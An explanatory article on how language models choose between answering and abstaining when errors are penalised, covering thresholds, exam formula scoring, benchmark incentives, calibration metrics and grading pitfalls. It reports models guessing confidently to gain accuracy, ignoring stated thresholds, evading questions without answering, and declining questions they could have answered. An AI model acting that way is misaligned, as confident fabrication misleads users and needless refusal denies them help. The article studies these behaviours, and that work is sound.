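# How language models decide whether to guess when wrong answers are penalised

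## Why a penalty for wrong answers makes guessing a decision

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can produce a fluent answer to nearly any factual question, including questions whose answers they never learned. For example, PGGB stands for PanGenome Graph Builder, a piece of genomics software. A model asked what the initials stand for can give the correct name, give a wrong one, or abstain by replying "I don't know" or asking where the user met the term. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, put the question to three chatbots in November 2025, and all three guessed. ChatGPT answered "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth", Claude named an investment fund, and DeepSeek answered "Perfect Guard Group Buy".

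Whether guessing was a poor choice depends on the penalty for a wrong answer. Even a wild guess can only help when there is no penalty, but when wrong answers lose points, a guess can also lower the score, so the risk may not be worth taking.

### The answering rule

Suppose that a correct answer earns 1 point, declining earns 0 and a wrong answer costs L points. Let p be the probability that the model's best answer is correct. Answering then gains 1 point with probability p and loses L points with probability 1 − p, so on average it is worth

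p − L(1 − p).

Declining is worth 0. Answering therefore pays when p is greater than L(1 − p), which rearranges to

p > t, where t = L/(1 + L).

The number t is the threshold, which can also be understood without algebra. L is the number of correct answers needed to make up for one mistake, so at L = 3 a test-taker breaks even with three right answers for every wrong one, a success rate of 75%.

| Penalty L | Threshold t | Average value of answering when p = 0.6 |
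|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | +0.6 |
| 1 | 0.5 | +0.2 |
| 3 | 0.75 | −0.6 |
| 9 | 0.9 | −3 |
| 99 | 0.99 | −39 |

A model with a 60% chance of being right should answer when the penalty L is 1, because its expected score is 0.6 − 0.4 = +0.2. If L rises to 3, the expected score falls to 0.6 − 3 × 0.4 = −0.6, so the model should decline, even though its chance of being right hasn't changed.

The value of answering also equals (1 + L)(p − t), a form that makes the cost of a bad decision easier to read. At L = 9, a model that answers with p = 0.8 loses a full point on average, while a model that declines with p = 0.95 gives up half a point. Close to the threshold the choice hardly matters. Far from it the two mistakes are very unequal, since needless silence can never cost more than 1 point and a hopeless guess costs L. (All this assumes a test-taker who wants the highest average score. Someone who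 needs a fixed mark to pass might sensibly gamble more, or less.)

Kalai and colleagues mostly describe the same choice using a reward for declining, with 1 point for a correct answer, t points for an abstention and 0 for an error. The expected score is then p for answering and t for declining, so the rule is again to answer when p exceeds t. Subtracting t from every score and dividing by 1 − t gives the penalty version. With t = 0.75, the scores 1, 0.75 and 0 become 1, 0 and −3. Every total changes in the same way, so the ranking of test-takers stays the same. The two versions create the same incentives, but whether a language model responds the same way to "errors cost 3 points" and "declining earns 75% credit" is an empirical question.

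### Exams and pattern recognition

Long before language models existed, critics of early multiple-choice tests complained that examinees could gain marks by luck, and test designers responded with a "correction for guessing". Robert Frary's 1988 *NCME Instructional Module on Formula Scoring of Multiple-Choice Tests* gives the corrected score as R − W/(k − 1), where R is the number of right answers, W is the number of wrong answers and k is the number of options per question. Omitted questions neither add nor subtract marks. An examinee with 25 right, 12 wrong and 13 omitted on a five-option test scores 25 − 12/4 = 22.

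In the notation above, the correction sets L = 1/(k − 1), which gives t = 1/k, exactly the success rate of a blind guess. Someone who guesses blindly on 40 four-option questions can expect 10 right and 30 wrong, for a score of 10 − 30/3 = 0. Guessing with partial knowledge still raises the expected score. In Frary's example, an examinee who can rule out one wrong option on each of 15 such questions can expect 5 right and 10 wrong, a gain of 1⅔ points. Researchers now use much larger penalties with language models. Setting L = 3 raises the confidence needed to justify an answer to above 75%, compared with above 25% on a four-option exam with the classic correction.

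Human examinees did not reliably make the choice that maximised their expected score. For years they were usually told not to guess when unsure, until the psychometrician Frederick Davis pointed out in 1967 that people who ignored this instruction would tend to outscore equally able people who followed it. Frary also mentions studies in which examinees went back to questions they had left blank and did better than chance, so they would have gained points by answering the first time. But an examinee who believes a wrong answer loses points by giving it, while a timid examinee with the same false belief scores higher by leaving the question blank. The final mark therefore depends on both what people know and how readily they commit to an answer.

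When wrong answers are penalised, a student's score depends partly on their willingness to take risks, but exam designers can tolerate this. The simulations in *Optimal Correction for Guessing in Multiple-Choice Tests* support a relatively high penalty, because the disadvantage to risk-averse students is small compared with the measurement error that the penalty prevents. For someone deciding how far to rely on a language model, its readiness to commit to an answer is useful information in itself.

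Engineers reached the same rule for pattern-recognition systems that may reject an input instead of classifying it. Chow (1970), in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff*, described the best policy for such a system, and Hellman and Raviv (1970), in *Probability of Error, Equivocation, and the Chernoff Bound*, restated it a few months later. The system should reject an input whenever the probability of the most likely class falls below a threshold, which depends on the relative penalties for error and rejection. Charoenphakdee, Cui and colleagues (2020), in *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification*, give the modern form. If the penalty is 1 for an error and c for a rejection, the system should answer only when its top probability exceeds 1 − c. When c is 0.2, the threshold is 0.8, which corresponds to L = 4.

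Chow's rule only requires a system to determine whether its probability of being right is above the threshold. Charoenphakdee and colleagues point out that a system with a threshold of 0.8 does not need to distinguish 0.88 from 0.96, since it answers either way. In their survey *Machine Learning with a Reject Option*, Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues (2021) likewise note that when a system compares a confidence score with a cut-off, the score need only fall on the correct side. However, *Multiple Reject Thresholds*, a paper that tests its method on remote-sensing images, shows that Chow's rule no longer gives the best trade-off between errors and rejections when the estimated probabilities are wrong.

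### Why accuracy rewards guessing

Most tests of language models set L to 0. They report accuracy, the share of all questions the model answered correctly, and count "I don't know" as a failure. The threshold is then also 0, so any answer with a chance of being right has a better expected score than declining. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues use this to explain why models still hallucinate, or state plausible falsehoods, in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) and their 2026 article in *Nature*.

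Suppose a grader gives every reply either 1 or 0, always gives 0 to an abstention, and would give 1 to at least one of the finitely many replies available. Even if a model has no idea which reply that is, it must assign some reply a probability above zero of being correct, and that reply has a higher expected score than abstaining. This holds regardless of what the model knows or which tools it has. According to the 2025 preprint, a model with web search faces the same incentive whenever the search doesn't return a confident answer. Better models would still face it too, because no model could find some answers, such as a private person's unlisted birthday.

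A pair of OpenAI models shows how much accuracy can hide. On SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, Kalai and colleagues found that o4-mini answered 20.6% correctly, got 76.8% wrong and declined the remaining 2.6%. GPT-5-mini answered 16.0% correctly, got 20.8% wrong and declined 63.2%. By accuracy, o4-mini is the better model. Charge one point per error and, for every 100 questions, o4-mini scores −56.2 and GPT-5-mini −4.8. The ranking flips at a penalty of only about 0.08 points, roughly a twelfth of what a correct answer earns. (At L = 1 both would still have done better to decline everything and take 0.)

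Kalai and colleagues selected ten benchmarks from four prominent leaderboards in mid-2025. The preprint's summary lists nine that grade answers as either right or wrong and give no credit for "I don't know": GPQA, MMLU-Pro, IFEval, Omni-MATH, BBH, the hardest level of MATH, MuSR, SWE-bench and Humanity's Last Exam. They range from multiple-choice science questions to software repairs that must pass a set of tests. The tenth, WildBench, uses a language model to rate replies to real user requests on a ten-point scale. On that scale, "I don't know" might earn 3 or 4 for being unhelpful, while a fair reply with factual errors earns 5 or 6. Language-model graders also encourage guessing because they sometimes mark long wrong answers as correct.

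The review covers only ten benchmarks, chosen for their prominence. HELM, the collection behind one of the leaderboards, also contains tests in which "I don't know" can be the right answer, though its main capabilities ranking excludes them. Still, the review establishes what the most visible scores rewarded at the time. Kalai and colleagues argue that hallucination persists because developers use these scores to choose data, training methods and finished models. This is plausible. They report an experiment with four frontier models in which a procedure that reduced errors also lowered accuracy, so a developer who adopted it would have scored lower on the leaderboard. But neither the review nor the experiment shows what any developer actually did.

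### Stating the penalty in the prompt

A model can't respond to a penalty that only the grader knows about, though the penalty can still change how models rank. Kalai and colleagues therefore propose an "open rubric", in which the prompt states how the grader will score correct answers, errors and abstentions. Their preprint suggests adding an instruction to each question that begins "Answer only if you are > t confident" and then gives the points. (It lists a penalty of 2 for t = 0.75, but this is a mistake, as the formula gives 3.) If the grader scores only accuracy, the instruction would tell the model to make its best guess even if unsure.

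If the prompt doesn't state the penalty, any choice of L is open to dispute. Anthropic's "net score" and AA-Omniscience, a benchmark of factual knowledge, both set L = 1, which implies a threshold of 50%. That is too low for a question about a lift's load limit and probably too high for a pub quiz. A cautious model and a bold one will each win under some hidden penalty, and neither result shows which is better at judging when to answer. If the prompt states the penalty, one model can in principle be best at every value of L, by answering more often when the penalty is low and less often when it is high. The preprint calls this behavioural calibration, and an evaluator can check for it by comparing right and wrong answers across thresholds, without asking the model to state any probabilities.

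When GPT-5-mini was told that only correct answers count and that it should guess if unsure, it declined 1.5% of the SimpleQA questions instead of 63.2%. Its accuracy rose to 21.8%, above o4-mini's 20.2%, so its earlier deficit had come from declining questions rather than from a lack of knowledge.

Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that people rarely specify a confidence threshold in their prompts, so tests without a stated rubric are closer to ordinary use. Someone asking about a drug dose, for example, does not say how heavily a mistake should be penalised. A test with a hidden rubric could also measure whether the model can work out for itself how serious an error would be. Good behaviour under a stated penalty therefore shows that a model can adjust when told the penalty, but not what it does when nobody mentions one. The scoring also has no category for a hedged reply such as "I would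 guess 1987", which a person might find more useful than either a flat answer or a refusal.

### Calibration and discrimination

The threshold is a probability, so to use it, a model needs an estimate of its own chance of being right. Researchers call this estimate the model's confidence. They may measure it from what the model writes, the probabilities it assigns to words or its internal activations, and these measurements may disagree.

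Calibration is how closely confidence matches the actual frequency of being correct. For example, if a weather forecaster is well calibrated, it rains on about 70% of the days with a 70% forecast of rain. Discrimination is how well confidence ranks correct answers above wrong ones, regardless of how high or low the confidence is overall. To see how researchers measure both, suppose a model gives four answers with confidence 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6, and only the answer at 0.7 is wrong.

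- Expected calibration error (ECE) sorts answers into groups by confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and averages the gaps, weighted by group size. The top two answers have average confidence 0.85 and accuracy 1, the bottom two 0.65 and 0.5. Both gaps are 0.15, so the ECE is 0.15. With all four in one group it would be 0, since average confidence and accuracy are both 0.75. The figure depends on the grouping.
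- AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures discrimination. It is the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. Here the wrong answer ranks below two of the three correct ones, which gives 2/3, or about 0.67. A coin toss gives 0.5.
- The Brier score is the average squared distance between confidence and outcome, with 1 for correct and 0 for wrong: (0.01 + 0.04 + 0.49 + 0.16)/4 = 0.175. Lower is better, and both calibration and discrimination affect it.

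At L = 3 the threshold is 0.75, so this model should give its first two answers and withhold the other two. That earns 2 points, against 3 − 3 = 0 for answering everything. A second model is also right three times in four but has confidence 0.75 in every answer. It is perfectly calibrated, but its AUROC is 0.5 because it gives right and wrong answers the same confidence, and its expected score at L = 3 is 0 whether it answers or not. Halving the first model's confidences, to 0.45, 0.4, 0.35 and 0.3, leaves its ranking and AUROC unchanged. But the model then declines all four questions even at L = 1, where the threshold is 0.5 and answering them would have earned 2 points.

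An engineer with a set of marked answers could compensate for that last model by halving the threshold too. No one makes that adjustment when a model is given a threshold of 75% in its prompt, so under an open rubric the level of the model's confidence matters as well as how it ranks answers, at least near the threshold.

None of these figures measures how often a model hallucinates. Kalai and colleagues point out that a model that is always wrong and always reports 0% confidence has a calibration error of zero, while a model that is always right but reports 0% confidence has the worst possible error. The effect on the user depends on whether the model gives its answer or withholds it.

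To decide whether to answer under a penalty, a model must therefore estimate how likely its best answer is to be correct and compare that estimate with t. These steps need not be separate operations inside the model, but either can go wrong without the other. Suppose that L = 1, that the model's answer has a 60% chance of being correct, and that the model declines. It may have estimated the chance at 40% and applied the threshold correctly, or it may have estimated 60% and declined anyway. In both cases it scores 0, whereas answering would have scored +0.2 on average.

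## What the scores measure

The simplest measures of penalised guessing use three shares of the question set, which add up to 1: the share the model answered correctly (C), the share it answered wrongly (W), and the share it declined (D). These measures ignore the model's confidence. If a model declines a question it had a 60% chance of getting right, the grader records only that it declined.

The table shows the measures for the SimpleQA replies that Kalai and colleagues collected from GPT-5-mini and o4-mini, two OpenAI models from 2025. The prompt did not include a scoring rule.

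| Measure | Formula | GPT-5-mini | o4-mini | What improves it besides knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | C | 16.0% | 20.6% | Guessing more |
| Coverage | C + W | 36.8% | 97.4% | Guessing more |
| Accuracy on answered questions | C/(C + W) | 43.5% | 21.1% | Declining the hardest questions |
| Error rate | W | 20.8% | 76.8% | Declining more |
| Penalised score at L = 1, per 100 questions | 100 × (C − LW) | −4.8 | −56.2 | Declining when the chance of being right is below t |
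| Hallucination rate (AA-Omniscience) | W/(W + D) | 24.8% | 96.7% | Declining more |

Accuracy on answered questions shows how far to trust an answer once the model has given one, and by this measure GPT-5-mini was about twice as reliable as o4-mini. But a model that answered one easy question and declined the other 4,325 could score 100%, so the figure means little without the coverage next to it. The penalised score combines the two:

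score = (1 + L) × coverage × (accuracy on answered questions − t).

A model therefore beats the always-abstain baseline only if its accuracy on answered questions exceeds the threshold. GPT-5-mini's score stays above zero until L reaches about 0.77, and o4-mini's until about 0.27. Once a model is below the baseline, it can raise its score by declining more questions, even ones picked at random. If o4-mini had withheld a random half of its answers, its score at L = 1 would have risen from −56.2 to about −28.1 with no improvement in knowledge or judgement.

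The two models' ranking reverses at a penalty of about 0.08, which is o4-mini's 4.6 extra correct answers per 100 questions divided by its 56 extra errors. The same calculation shows when a change to a single model raises its score. Kalai and colleagues had models answer each question twice, judge whether the two answers agreed, and decline if they didn't. With no scoring rule in the prompt, Google's Gemini 3 Pro gave about 10 fewer correct answers and about 19 fewer wrong ones per 100 questions, so the method raises its score once the penalty L exceeds roughly 0.5. GPT-5 gave about 7 fewer correct answers and about 30 fewer wrong ones, so its threshold is about 0.23.

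Adding a line to the prompt that told GPT-5-mini to guess if unsure raised its accuracy above o4-mini's. It also raised its error rate from 20.8% to 76.7% and its hallucination rate from 25% to 98%, and lowered its score at L = 1 to −54.9. The model gave 5.8 more correct answers and 55.9 more wrong ones per 100 questions, so if its other answers stayed much the same, about 9% of the extra answers were right. Without the instruction, it was right on 43.5% of the questions it chose to answer, so it had evidently been declining questions it was less likely to get right.

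### Different models behind the same net score

*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) uses the L = 1 score as its headline figure, the Omniscience Index, which is 100 × (C − W) and runs from −100 to 100. The benchmark has 6,000 questions on 42 topics, from law to software engineering. The prompt tells models that they should answer only if confident and that declining is better than being wrong, but it gives no numbers.

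A model that gets half the questions right and half wrong scores 0 on this index, as does one that gets 10% right, 10% wrong and declines the rest, and one that never answers. These models would behave very differently as assistants. At L = 3 their scores would be −100, −20 and 0, so the tie depends on the choice of penalty.

The published results show similar mixtures. At the benchmark's launch in November 2025, GPT-5 on its high reasoning setting had an accuracy of 39% and a hallucination rate of 81%, which implies about 49% wrong answers and an index of about −10. Anthropic's Claude 4.5 Haiku had an accuracy of 16% and a hallucination rate of 26%, which implies about 22% wrong answers and an index of about −6. GPT-5 answered far more questions correctly, but Haiku has the better index because it declined much more often. Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that a model that declined every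 question would have come fourth, since only three of the 36 models scored above zero. They add that no model came close to doing this, as the lowest share of questions attempted was 42%.

### What "hallucination rate" can mean

The AA-Omniscience hallucination rate is meant to show how a model responds when it lacks the correct answer, so its denominator is every question the model didn't get right, including those it declined. A model that declines every question gets the best possible rate, 0%, even though it is useless.

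A model's hallucination rate can also rise when it learns more. Suppose GPT-5-mini learned the answers to 10 more questions in every 100, all of which it used to decline. It would still make 20.8 errors per 100 questions, and its score at L = 1 would rise from −4.8 to +5.2. But the hallucination rate divides errors by the number of questions not answered correctly, which would fall from 84 to 74, so the rate would rise from 25% to 28%. If the model had instead learned the answers to 10 questions it used to get wrong, the rate would have fallen to 15%.

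"Hallucination rate" also refers to other formulas. Kalai and colleagues use it for W, wrong answers as a share of all questions, which gives 20.8% for GPT-5-mini. A reader might reasonably take it to mean the share of the model's answers that are wrong, which is 56.5%. *Comparative assessment of large language models for microbial phenotype assignment* reports hallucination rates from 0.5% to 92% across 57 models on questions about invented species. The prompt allowed the reply "NA", and any other classification counted as a hallucination, so a model that knew nothing could do well by declining every question.

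### Scores at several penalties

A score at one penalty is a single point on a curve, and an evaluator can draw the rest in two ways. The first is to rescore the same replies at other penalties. This gives a straight line, C − LW, which starts at the model's accuracy, C, and falls by its error rate, W, for each extra point of penalty, L. Two such lines can cross only once. The second way is to state each penalty in the prompt and ask the questions again, so that the model can change its decisions. A test-taker that knew its own chances and followed the threshold would then have a curve that flattens as L rises and never drops below zero.

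Kalai and colleagues drew the second kind of curve for four leading models of late 2025. The scores below are per 100 SimpleQA questions, without the consistency procedure. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) reproduces the scores for the two higher penalties.

| Model | L = 0 | L = 1 | L = 3 | L = 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71 | 46 | −5 | −150 |
| GPT-5 | 50 | 18 | −31 | −134 |
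| Grok 4 | 49 | 22 | −17 | −119 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 46 | 14 | −20 | −101 |

Gemini 3 Pro ranks first when the penalty for a wrong answer, L, is 0 and last when it is 9, while Claude Opus 4.5 ranks last at 0 and first at 9. Kalai and colleagues ran every model on default settings without equalising cost, so this isn't a controlled comparison, but it shows that a leaderboard with one fixed penalty can miss large changes in ranking.

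The shape of a curve can also show whether a model's replies changed as the penalty rose. Gemini 3 Pro's score falls by about 25 points for each extra point of penalty from L = 0 to L = 9, much as it would if the model had given the same replies every time. Claude Opus 4.5's score falls by 32 points over the first step but by only 13 or 14 per point of penalty between L = 3 and L = 9. This slowing decline means its replies did change, though not by enough to keep its score above zero.

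Averaging such a curve into one number gives a result that depends on how the evaluator expresses the penalty. Averaged over the four penalties in the table, Claude Opus 4.5 scores −15 and Grok 4 scores −16. If the same results are converted to the version that gives credit of t for declining, Grok 4 leads by 65 to 63. The two versions rank the models the same way at any single penalty, but the conversion multiplies every gap between them by 1 − t, which is a tenth at L = 9, so the high penalties dominate the first average and count for much less in the second.

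### The monotonicity check

A score curve adds up results over all the questions, so it can look sensible even if the individual decisions aren't. Moon therefore also checks decisions one question at a time. If a model's estimate of its chance of being right doesn't depend on the threshold in the prompt, then a model that declines a question at one threshold should also decline it at every higher one. For example, if it declines at t = 0.5, it must put its chance at 50% or less, so it should also decline at 0.75 and 0.9.

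Whether this holds can't be determined from total coverage. A model might answer questions 1 to 50 out of 100 when t is 0.5, and questions 51 to 90 when t is 0.75. Coverage would fall from 50% to 40%, as it should, but at the higher threshold the model would be answering only questions it had declined at the lower one.

Passing the check proves little, because a model that answers every question or declines every question will pass. Failures are more informative, but they have several possible causes. Random variation in how a model generates text can reverse a close decision. Moon avoided this by always taking the most probable next word, and still found failures on 1.4% to 40.1% of questions, depending on the model. Moon also points out that mentioning a high threshold might change the model's estimate of how likely it is to be right, in which case its decisions could be consistent with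 the changed estimate. The failure rate also depends on the number of thresholds, because each extra one adds another opportunity for inconsistent decisions.

### Scoring the whole distribution

All these measures look only at the reply the model gave. On a multiple-choice test, an evaluator with access to the model's probabilities can also see how it weighed the options it didn't choose. Burns (2025), in *Measuring Language Model Hallucinations Through Distributional Correctness*, proposes a score that uses them. "I don't know" becomes an extra option, and the Distributional Correctness Score (DCS) is

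DCS = (p_c − P_w) × (1 − p_idk),

where p_c is the probability on the correct option, P_w the total on all wrong options and p_idk the probability on "I don't know". The score runs from −1, for certainty in a wrong answer, to +1, for certainty in the right one. Certainty in "I don't know" gives 0.

In Burns's main example, two models each put 40% on the correct option. The first spreads 59% over wrong options and puts 1% on "I don't know", so it scores (0.40 − 0.59) × 0.99 = −0.19. The second puts 21% on wrong options and 39% on "I don't know", so it scores (0.40 − 0.21) × 0.61 = +0.12. Both would get full marks for accuracy and under penalised guessing, because both would choose the correct option as their most probable answer.

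DCS can also take a penalty. Multiplying P_w by L makes full commitment to an answer better than full abstention when the chance of being right exceeds L/(1 + L), the same threshold as before. (Burns's definition requires that the weight on wrong answers be no larger than the weight on correct ones, which would rule out thresholds above 50%. The paper nevertheless goes on to recommend a weight of 3 for a threshold of 75%.)

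Burns tested six models small enough for a single consumer graphics card on 12 existing benchmarks. On half of the benchmarks, every model's average score was negative. The best score was 0.19, for Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam that it answered with 67.8% accuracy. DCS can also show uncertainty that isn't visible in the model's final choice. On TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, Mistral 7B scored almost exactly zero at L = 1 but −0.34 on DCS, because it placed a lot of probability on false options.

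The number of options partly explains the negative averages, which Burns takes as a sign of a tendency to hallucinate. A model that cannot tell which answer is right and spreads its probability evenly over four options and "I don't know" scores (0.2 − 0.6) × 0.8 = −0.32. With two options it scores exactly 0. DialoGPT-Medium, the weakest model on average, scored −0.34 on MMLU, close to the score for an even spread, while nearly every result on the two-option tests COPA, PIQA and Winogrande was slightly above zero. An average of −0.3 on a four-option test can therefore come from an even spread, without high confidence in any wrong answer. A better model would have put that probability on "I don't know", but failing to do so is a milder fault than confident error.

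Using DCS as a target is also a problem because it is deliberately not a proper scoring rule. Under a proper scoring rule, such as the Brier score, a test-taker does best by reporting its true probabilities. If a model is 60% sure of one option and 40% sure of another, its expected DCS is 0.6 × 0.2 − 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.04 when it reports those figures, but 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 when it claims 100% certainty in the first option. Burns defends this choice by arguing that exam questions have definite answers, so the aim should be trustworthy behaviour and not accurate forecasts. That is reasonable for comparing models that haven't been trained on the score, but training on it would teach models to claim certainty in any answer they thought more likely than not.

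DCS also needs a fixed list of options. SimpleQA has none, so there an evaluator has to work from the text of the reply.

### What counts as declining

Each reply has to be graded as correct, wrong or declined, and because there are thousands of replies, the grader is usually another language model. Many replies don't fit neatly into these categories. Jackson and colleagues give the example of a question that asks for the heating value of coal coke to one decimal place. The reference answer is 24.8, and their grader marks "25" as partially correct. A partially correct reply scores zero in the Omniscience Index. It also lowers the hallucination rate just as declining would, because it counts in the denominator but not as an error. SimpleQA has no such category, so its grader would have to mark the same reply as correct, wrong or declined.

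Abstentions are even harder to identify, because a model can fail to answer without saying so. Moon compared two ways of finding them. The first used a language model, Qwen3-30B, to judge whether a reply attempted an answer. The second used a keyword rule that looked for phrases such as "I don't know" or "not sure" in the first sentence. The keyword rule counts "I'm not sure, but I think it was 1987" as an abstention, and it counts a paragraph of background that never gives the date as a wrong answer.

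On 240 randomly chosen replies, the language-model judge matched carefully checked labels 97.1% of the time and the keyword rule 83.8%. On another 60 replies where the two disagreed, the judge was right on 86.7% and the rule on 10%. The judge is better at classifying content, but it also counts evasions as abstentions. For three of the four model families in Moon's main study, nearly all the abstentions it found were ones the tested model had not declared at the start of its reply. It is debatable whether a model that rambles without answering the question has followed an instruction to abstain.

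The choice can matter more than most differences between models. For the released version of OLMo 3 7B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, the score at L = 3 was −23 per 100 questions with the language-model grader, while a second score based on the keyword rule was −54. Differences in how abstentions were coded accounted for about 27 of the 31 points between them. Moon's finding that all 12 of the main models scored below zero at this penalty still held when the grader changed, but some of the comparisons between models' decisions and their confidence did not.

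Unfinished replies can also distort the scores. Moon cut most models off after 256 tokens (word fragments), and an early training version of SmolLM3, another small open model, reached this limit on 99% of questions. The grader counted most of these truncated replies as abstentions. As a result, this version scored +16 at L = 3, while the version from the next training stage, which had learned to reply in the expected format, scored −108. The early version abstained just as often at t = 0.5 as at 0.9, so its good score was not due to caution. For OLMo 3 Think, a model that reasons at length before answering, Moon counted unfinished replies as abstentions and got −43 at L = 3. Counting them as wrong would have given −94.

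High penalties also magnify the effect of ordinary grading mistakes. Marking a correct answer as wrong lowers the score by 1 + L points, so at L = 9 one such mistake in 100 replies lowers their total score by 10 points. One of Moon's comparisons tested two methods of deciding whether to answer each of 500 questions. Changing about two grades per model would have erased the average difference between the methods at L = 3, and changing about three would have erased it at L = 9.

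## How to tell boldness from overconfidence

Even perfect grading wouldn't show why a model loses points by answering too often. Suppose the penalty L is 3, so the threshold t is 75%, and two models each have a 60% chance of being right on every question.

- The overconfident model puts its chance at 90%. It follows the scoring rule, and because 90% is above 75%, it answers.
- The bold model correctly puts its chance at 60%. It ignores the rule and answers anyway.

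The overconfident model and the bold model both score 0.6 − 3 × 0.4 = −0.6 points per question on average, and their replies look the same, but they need different fixes. Recalibration, which adjusts a model's confidence to match its record on marked questions, would lower the overconfident model's estimate to 60%, so the model would decline to answer and score 0. It wouldn't change the bold model's behaviour, because that model's estimate is already right. The bold model needs an external check, such as a program that withholds any answer with confidence below 75%. That program would let through all of the overconfident model's answers, because their stated confidence is above the threshold.

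Excessive caution also has two possible causes. Suppose two other models each have a 90% chance of being right but decline every question. One might be underconfident, so that it estimates its chance at 60% and declines in line with the rule. The other might estimate its chance correctly but decline anyway to avoid the risk of losing 3 points. Both score 0 and give up an average of 0.9 − 3 × 0.1 = 0.6 points per question.

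Researchers don't always distinguish boldness from overconfidence. Kalai and colleagues interpret the negative scores of four frontier models at L = 3 and L = 9 as strong overconfidence. The scores show that the models answered too often, but bold models with accurate confidence could have scored the same. In *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) call a model overconfident when it answers even though its stated confidence is below the threshold. By the definitions used here, that is boldness, because the model should have declined at that stated confidence.

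Raising the penalty L can distinguish an overconfident model from one that ignores the rule. The overconfident model stops answering once L passes 9, where the threshold passes 90%, while the other answers at any penalty. But a bold model might instead give the penalty too little weight. The rule is to answer when the odds of being right, which are the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong, exceed L. The odds are 1.5 at 60% and 9 at 90%. A model that correctly estimates 60% but treats every penalty as a sixth of its stated size will answer until L/6 reaches 1.5, so it also stops at L = 9. Multiplying the odds by six on every question has the same effect as dividing every penalty by six, so distinguishing these two models requires a separate measurement of confidence, however many decisions we observe.

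### Three sources of lost points

If we know a model's true chance of being right, we can split the gap between its expected score and full marks into three parts. The loss from not knowing is 1 point minus the best expected score at that chance, and that best score is 0 if the model should decline. The loss from poor confidence is the expected score the model would lose by applying the threshold to its own estimate instead of the true chance. The loss from a poor decision rule is the difference between the expected score from applying the threshold to its own estimate and the model's actual expected score. The split for the four invented models at L = 3 is as follows.

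| Model | Chance of being right | Confidence | Decision | Loss from not knowing | Loss from poor confidence | Loss from poor decision rule | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overconfident | 60% | 90% | Answers | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0 | −0.6 |
| Bold | 60% | 60% | Answers | 1.0 | 0 | 0.6 | −0.6 |
| Underconfident | 90% | 60% | Declines | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0 | 0 |
| Risk-averse | 90% | 90% | Declines | 0.4 | 0 | 0.6 | 0 |

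Two faults can also cancel out. Suppose a model has a 60% chance of being right and estimates it at 90%, but is overcautious and doesn't answer. It scores 0, which is the best it could do. Overconfidence alone would have led it to answer and lose 0.6 points on average, but its excess caution prevents this. Recalibrating the model would not improve its score, and making it follow the correct decision rule without recalibrating it would lower its score.

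Ignorance alone can't push a model's expected score below zero, because the model can decline every question. But it does affect how many points a model loses by using a bad rule for when to answer. At L = 3, a model with a 95% chance of being right on each question loses nothing by answering them all, but a model with a 40% chance scores −1.4 per question on average. Moon therefore warns that a negative score can't separate ignorance from bad decisions. When forced to answer, the 12 small open models in Moon's main study were right on only 35% to 61% of questions. Their negative scores at L = 3 came with very different abstention rates. Versions of OLMo 3 declined 48% to 70% of the questions, while versions of Tulu 3 declined only 5% or 6%.

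### Measures that need a confidence estimate

Nobody can observe the true chance that a particular answer to a real question is correct, so researchers use an estimate of the model's confidence, c. The simplest measure is policy consistency, the share of questions on which the model answers or declines as the threshold prescribes for c. At L = 3, a model is inconsistent if it answers with a stated confidence of 60% or declines with a stated confidence of 90%. Policy consistency counts small and large departures from the threshold equally. A model can also score perfectly at every penalty by stating 100% confidence in everything and answering every question.

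Regret takes the size of the error into account. By the model's own estimate, answering is worth (1 + L)(c − t) points and declining is worth 0, so a wrong decision costs

regret = (1 + L) × |c − t|,

and a decision that agrees with the threshold has no regret. The bold model above has a regret of 4 × 0.15 = 0.6 on each question, which is what it really loses. The overconfident model has a regret of 0, although it loses just as much, because its decision was right by its own estimate.

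The same thing happens with real models. In the RiskEval tests, Wang and colleagues stated a penalty in the prompt and asked for a decision and a numerical confidence. The table shows results for two of their ten models on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult academic questions, averaged over penalties of 10 and above. Scores and regrets are divided by 1 + L so that the highest penalties don't dominate the averages.

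| | Qwen3-Next-Think | GPT-5-nano |
|---|---|---|
| Average stated confidence | 93.5% | 50.6% |
| Policy consistency | 49.2% | 19.2% |
| Regret by the model's stated confidence | 0.025 | 0.368 |
| Actual score | −0.790 | −0.688 |
| Score if the threshold were applied to stated confidence | −0.369 | −0.004 |

Qwen had the lowest regret of the ten models, yet it lost more points than GPT-5-nano. Answering with a stated confidence of 93% when the threshold was 95%, for example, gave it a regret of only 0.02, but most such answers were wrong. Its confidence and accuracy differed by an average of 82 percentage points. Enforcing the threshold would have recovered a little over half of its losses; the rest came from answers with stated confidence above the threshold. For GPT-5-nano, enforcing the threshold would have removed almost the entire loss. This is little evidence of good judgement, because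 its stated confidence was so far below the thresholds, all above 90%, that it would have declined nearly every question.

These figures depend on the assumption that a model's stated confidence is the estimate it uses when deciding whether to answer. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that a model's internal probability might agree better with its decisions than the number it writes. A model that states 60% and answers at a threshold of 75% would then look bold when it was acting on an inflated internal estimate. A bold model could also be mistaken for an overconfident one. The reply alone can't show which is the case, so it helps to measure confidence in more than one way.

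Declined questions are also hard to assess because they leave no answer to mark. To find out whether a model was right to decline, an evaluator has to ask again and require an answer. Moon did this with a prompt that forbade abstaining, then asked each model how likely its answer was to be correct. But a model may answer differently when the prompt changes, so the forced answer isn't always the one it would have given the first time.

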